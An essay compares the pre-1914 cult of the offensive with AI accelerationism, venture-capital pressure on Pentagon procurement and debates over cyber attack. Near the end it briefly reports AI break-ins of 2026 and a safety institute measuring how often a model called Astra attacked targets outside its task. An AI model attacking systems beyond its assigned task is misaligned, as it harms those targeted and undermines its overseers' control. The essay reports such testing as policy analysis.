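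Hoffman himself condemned DOGE. "Speed is not a problem. Risks are a problem," he said, and gave the example of firing nuclear safety inspectors by mistake. He thinks governments should accept some inefficiency to reduce risk.

A simple calculation shows why the same gamble can suit a company and not a government. Suppose a start-up has a 10 per cent chance of winning its market. Rushing adds a 30 per cent risk of collapse but gives the company a 20 per cent chance of winning if it doesn't collapse. Its overall chance is then 0.7 × 0.2, or 14 per cent, so it should rush if collapse does no further damage. If collapse also does damage worth L times the prize, rushing is better only when

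0.14 − 0.3L > 0.10, which means L < 0.13

So the start-up should rush only if the damage from failure would be less than about 13 per cent of the value of winning. Investors can lose only what they put in, which is often far below that limit. A nuclear accident or an AI disaster could do damage worth many times the gains from winning, and most of it would fall on people who had no share in those gains.

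### Venture capital and the Pentagon

Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, studies how investors' habits spread to the armed forces. Her paper *From blitzkrieg to blitzscaling* is about the arithmetic of venture capital and, despite its title, has little to do with Guderian. A fund usually has to make its money within about ten years, and about 6 per cent of investments produce 60 per cent of the returns. If a fund puts equal amounts into 100 companies and triples its money, the best six return 30 times what the fund put in, and the other 94 return about 1.3 times on average. Since nobody knows which six will win, investors push all of them to grow fast.

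Start-ups raise money every 12 to 18 months, but most Pentagon contracts took 18 to 24 months to finalise. So investors and their companies tried to change how the Pentagon buys. By Schwarz's account, they lobbied, hired more than 50 former Pentagon officials and went to court. SpaceX sued the Air Force in 2014, and Palantir, a data-analysis company, sued the Army in 2016. The Pentagon now makes more use of agreements that bypass its normal purchasing rules. These agreements are quicker but come with less oversight.

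Officials also adopted some of the investors' language. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, said at an event held by Andreessen's firm that "moving fast and breaking things is necessary to win wars", though she ruled out breaking the law. Her Replicator programme aimed to acquire thousands of small autonomous drones within two years, but reportedly had only hundreds by its August 2025 deadline.

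In *When War Becomes a Tech Product* (2025), Schwarz criticizes weapons makers for treating war as a product test and failure as progress. She fears that this approach will put unreliable weapons into use and kill civilians. A software company can fix a faulty app the day after its release, but no one can reverse the deaths caused by a faulty targeting system.

She shows clearly that investors gain from speed and have influenced the rules, but she has less evidence that the resulting weapons are worse. She calls the companies' promises unverifiable, but her own warnings are also mostly predictions. She accepts that the armed forces might benefit from more agility, and a judge ruled in Palantir's favour, so not every attack on the old system was motivated only by profit.

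### A cult of cyber attack

In "Cult of the Cyber Offensive" (Foreign Policy, January 2014), P. W. Singer and Allan Friedman compared the American belief that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace with the faith in attack before 1914. They also pointed out that the American military was spending 2.5 to 4 times as much on research into cyber attack as on cyber defence research.

A reply from the Council on Foreign Relations objects to counting only government spending on cyber defense. Private companies do most of the defending, and by the lowest estimate they spend $40 billion a year on it in the United States, more than ten times the Pentagon's budget for cyber operations. This is a good reply about spending, but it doesn't show whether cyberattacks are as easy as officials think.

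In *Cult of the Cyber Offensive*, which shares its title with an earlier article, Charles Smythe argues that attackers don't have the advantage in cyberspace. He thinks officials confuse spying and nuisance attacks, which are cheap, with attacks that do lasting damage, which are expensive. Of 272 recorded cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016, only 40 seriously damaged a network, and none killed anyone. Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked 984 Iranian centrifuges, cost an estimated 300 million dollars over six years and delayed Iran's nuclear program by one or two years.

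Smythe finds a bias similar to that of 1914 in the 2018 strategy of US Cyber Command, which called for "removing constraints on our speed and agility". He doesn't claim the parallel is exact. Snyder blamed weak civilian control of armies for the earlier bias, while Smythe blames exaggerated threats for the later one. Libicki (2014) also doubted that cyber war would be nearly as revolutionary as air power had been, and thought a classic book on cyber war would probably do harm.

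Smythe's figures end in 2016, before AI could write working attacks. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists lasting advantages on both sides. Defenders design the network and can watch what happens on it, while attackers choose the target and the time and need to succeed only once. AI may change how much each advantage matters, so a belief in the power of cyber attack that was exaggerated in 2014 could be closer to the truth now.

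### Testing the comparison with accelerationism

No critic seems to have compared e/acc or the AI race with the cult of the offensive at any length. The nearest texts make narrower points. Rendall and colleagues, for example, note that states have started preventive wars when they feared a rival would gain a decisive advantage. The table is therefore an analysis of how well the comparison would hold up, not a summary of anyone's argument.

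| Feature | Armies before 1914 | Accelerationists | Likeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faith in moving first | Leaders feared losing by a few days | Some fear losing to China by a few months | Strong for national-security advocates |
| Contempt for defence | French regulations favoured only attack | Andreessen counts risk management as an enemy | Partial |
| Will over material limits | Morale would carry men through gunfire | Ambition matters, but so do chips and electricity | Weak |
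| Institutional self-interest | Bigger budgets, prestige and independence | Higher valuations and fewer rules | Strong |
| Pressure of timetables | Plans that generals said nobody could change | Target dates that companies can change | Partial |
| Ignored warnings | Bloch and the losses at Port Arthur | Safety researchers and the AI break-ins of 2026 | Partial |

Chris McGuire, who worked in the Biden administration, wrote that "the consequences of losing the AI arms race are no longer theoretical", according to NonZero Newsletter. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a Washington think tank's claim that whoever leads in AI first will gain advantages that nobody can overcome. Leaders in 1914 also exaggerated how much a few days' delay could hurt them. But European armies had recent wars to learn from, while nobody has yet seen whether a few months' lead in superintelligence would matter.

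The belief in easy attack also affected alliances. *Transitions between peace and systemic war as bifurcations* (2022) explains that governments expected an ally left to fight alone to fall quickly, so they bound themselves more tightly to their allies and took a harder line in their allies' quarrels. Today, a government that considers a short lead in AI decisive could likewise have more reason to fight over Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips.

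One point of comparison is contempt for defence. Fabius Maximus' *The US Army brings us back to the future* (2009) quotes French regulations of October 1913 that accepted "no law but the offensive". Andreessen's manifesto lists "risk management" and "trust and safety" as enemies, and Mike Brock notes in a Techdirt essay that supporters of e/acc dismiss doubters as "decels" and "doomers". Both examples show contempt for caution, but many accelerationists want defences. Aschenbrenner wants AI labs to guard their models much more closely, and Verdon would make people liable for the AI systems they deploy.

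Andreessen sounds most like a writer of that period when he paraphrases Marinetti, the Futurist who called war the world's only hygiene. He applies Marinetti's demand that poetry attack the unknown to technology, which he says must be "a violent assault on the forces of the unknown". But accelerationists want more chips and power stations, and don't expect courage to make up for a lack of equipment. They also have years of measurements of what extra computing power can do.

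Verdon's claim that pessimism makes a bad future more likely resembles Foch's teaching about confidence in battle. Foch had a point, because frightened soldiers run away, but developers' confidence doesn't make an AI system safer.

Snyder's explanation of why officers favoured attacking, institutional self-interest, fits the investors well. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) describes how Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, cited the threat of China to argue for speed and deregulation at the Pentagon, a Palantir customer. Schwarz reports that Anduril, which makes AI-guided weapons, told potential investors that it would save Western civilisation "as we make tens of billions of dollars a year". The Quincy Institute's *Philosopher Kings or New-Age Militarists?* (2024) blames the rush into military AI partly on faith in "miracle weapons" but mainly on money.

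Snyder's point about weak civilian control fits less well, because American officials often want speed as much as the companies do. In January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to accept that moving too slowly was riskier than imperfect alignment. Self-interest doesn't explain everything either, since Anthropic delayed its next model and Hoffman, a venture capitalist, criticised DOGE. Self-interest also can't show that a belief is false, since an officer who wanted a bigger army could still have been right about the enemy.

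A team at Anduril uses the slogan "China 27", meaning that the company should disregard any weapon that wouldn't be ready for a war with China by 2027. The younger Moltke saw a similar deadline in 1914 because he feared Russia's growing army. Schwarz adds that investors can profit from the fear of a war whether or not it happens, because they may have sold their shares by then.

AI training can be paused, whereas Moltke told the Kaiser in 1914 that nobody could redirect the army. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September 2026 and started again within weeks. The danger would be greater with automatic systems that respond to an attack before a person can decide anything. A 2017 Carnegie Endowment collection of historical analogies for cyber conflict includes a chapter on "The 1914 Railroad Analogy".

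European armies knew how many men Japan had lost attacking Port Arthur and still concluded that attack worked. An accelerationist who treats the break-ins of 2026 only as proof that trial and error works may be making the same mistake. Other accelerationists take the danger seriously but still want to race. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, published by Marine Corps University, calls on the "Free World" to win the race to AGI and also avert the existential risks. The two cases differ in that some of the loudest warnings about AI now come from people who run AI companies, whereas Schlieffen, who planned Germany's attack on France, never campaigned to slow it.

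People also remember Bloch because he was largely right. In 1974, biologists warned about gene splicing, but the accidents they feared didn't happen. Anyone who judges warnings by 1914 alone is considering only one that came true, much as O'Reilly accuses Hoffman and Yeh of considering only companies that succeeded.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Developing a technology differs from attacking an enemy because it doesn't always involve an opponent. French infantry in 1914 advanced under enemy fire, but a company can develop a better battery without harming anyone. The comparison is most useful where speed is part of a contest, as it is with weapons and the race against China. It has little bearing on the argument that growth makes people richer, or on Bostrom's calculations of how many people would die during a delay.

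Fast offensives also sometimes succeed. Guderian's forces crossed the Meuse on 13 May 1940 and reached the Channel a week later, before French commanders could organise a response. Arbatov (2015), a Russian expert on arms control, cites Israel, which struck first in 1967 and defeated three larger neighbours. But he was writing about the need to prevent nuclear war, in which a first strike could destroy both sides.

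Farrell accepts that a crisis can justify speed and gives the example of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that helped produce Covid vaccines in less than a year. Officials overlapped the stages of testing and paid for factories before they knew whether the vaccines worked. But they kept the main safety rule, which required companies to complete large trials before vaccinating the public. The programme is therefore a better argument for government spending than for deregulation.

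Slow technological development doesn't fully explain France's defeat in 1940. France and its allies had more tanks than Germany, but the French spread many of theirs among the infantry. They also sent their best mobile reserve towards the Netherlands on the first day, which left them little to stop the German general Heinz Guderian.

People who want faster military AI think the generals' mistake in these wars was to underestimate a new technology. In a New York Times essay (also on OODA Loop), Raj Shah and Christopher Kirchhoff call the drone attacks on American-made tanks in Ukraine another "Maxim gun moment", after the early machine gun, and warn that the American military isn't ready for AI weapons. Hartung's *The NYT Op-ed Page Just Published an AI Weapons Infomercial* criticises their essay for promoting such weapons while ignoring the risks. The history of the machine gun supports part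 of each argument. Armies needed to understand what it could do, but buying more machine guns wouldn't have made it safe to charge at the enemy's.

Critics have also applied the label to very different policies. Van Evera used it in 1984 to warn about nuclear strategy, Singer and Friedman used it for hacking, and Fabius Maximus used it for American attempts to remake foreign societies. Because the label fits so many policies, applying it to one doesn't show that the policy is mistaken.

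The cult of the offensive shows that experienced professionals in several countries can share a dangerous belief for years, especially when the belief suits their institutions. Whether accelerationists are doing the same depends on facts about AI, such as how long a lead lasts and whether safety research keeps up with the models' abilities. Joffre's generation could not fully test its doctrine without a European war, but AI developers can test some of their beliefs in advance. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, measured how often Astra attacked targets outside its task.
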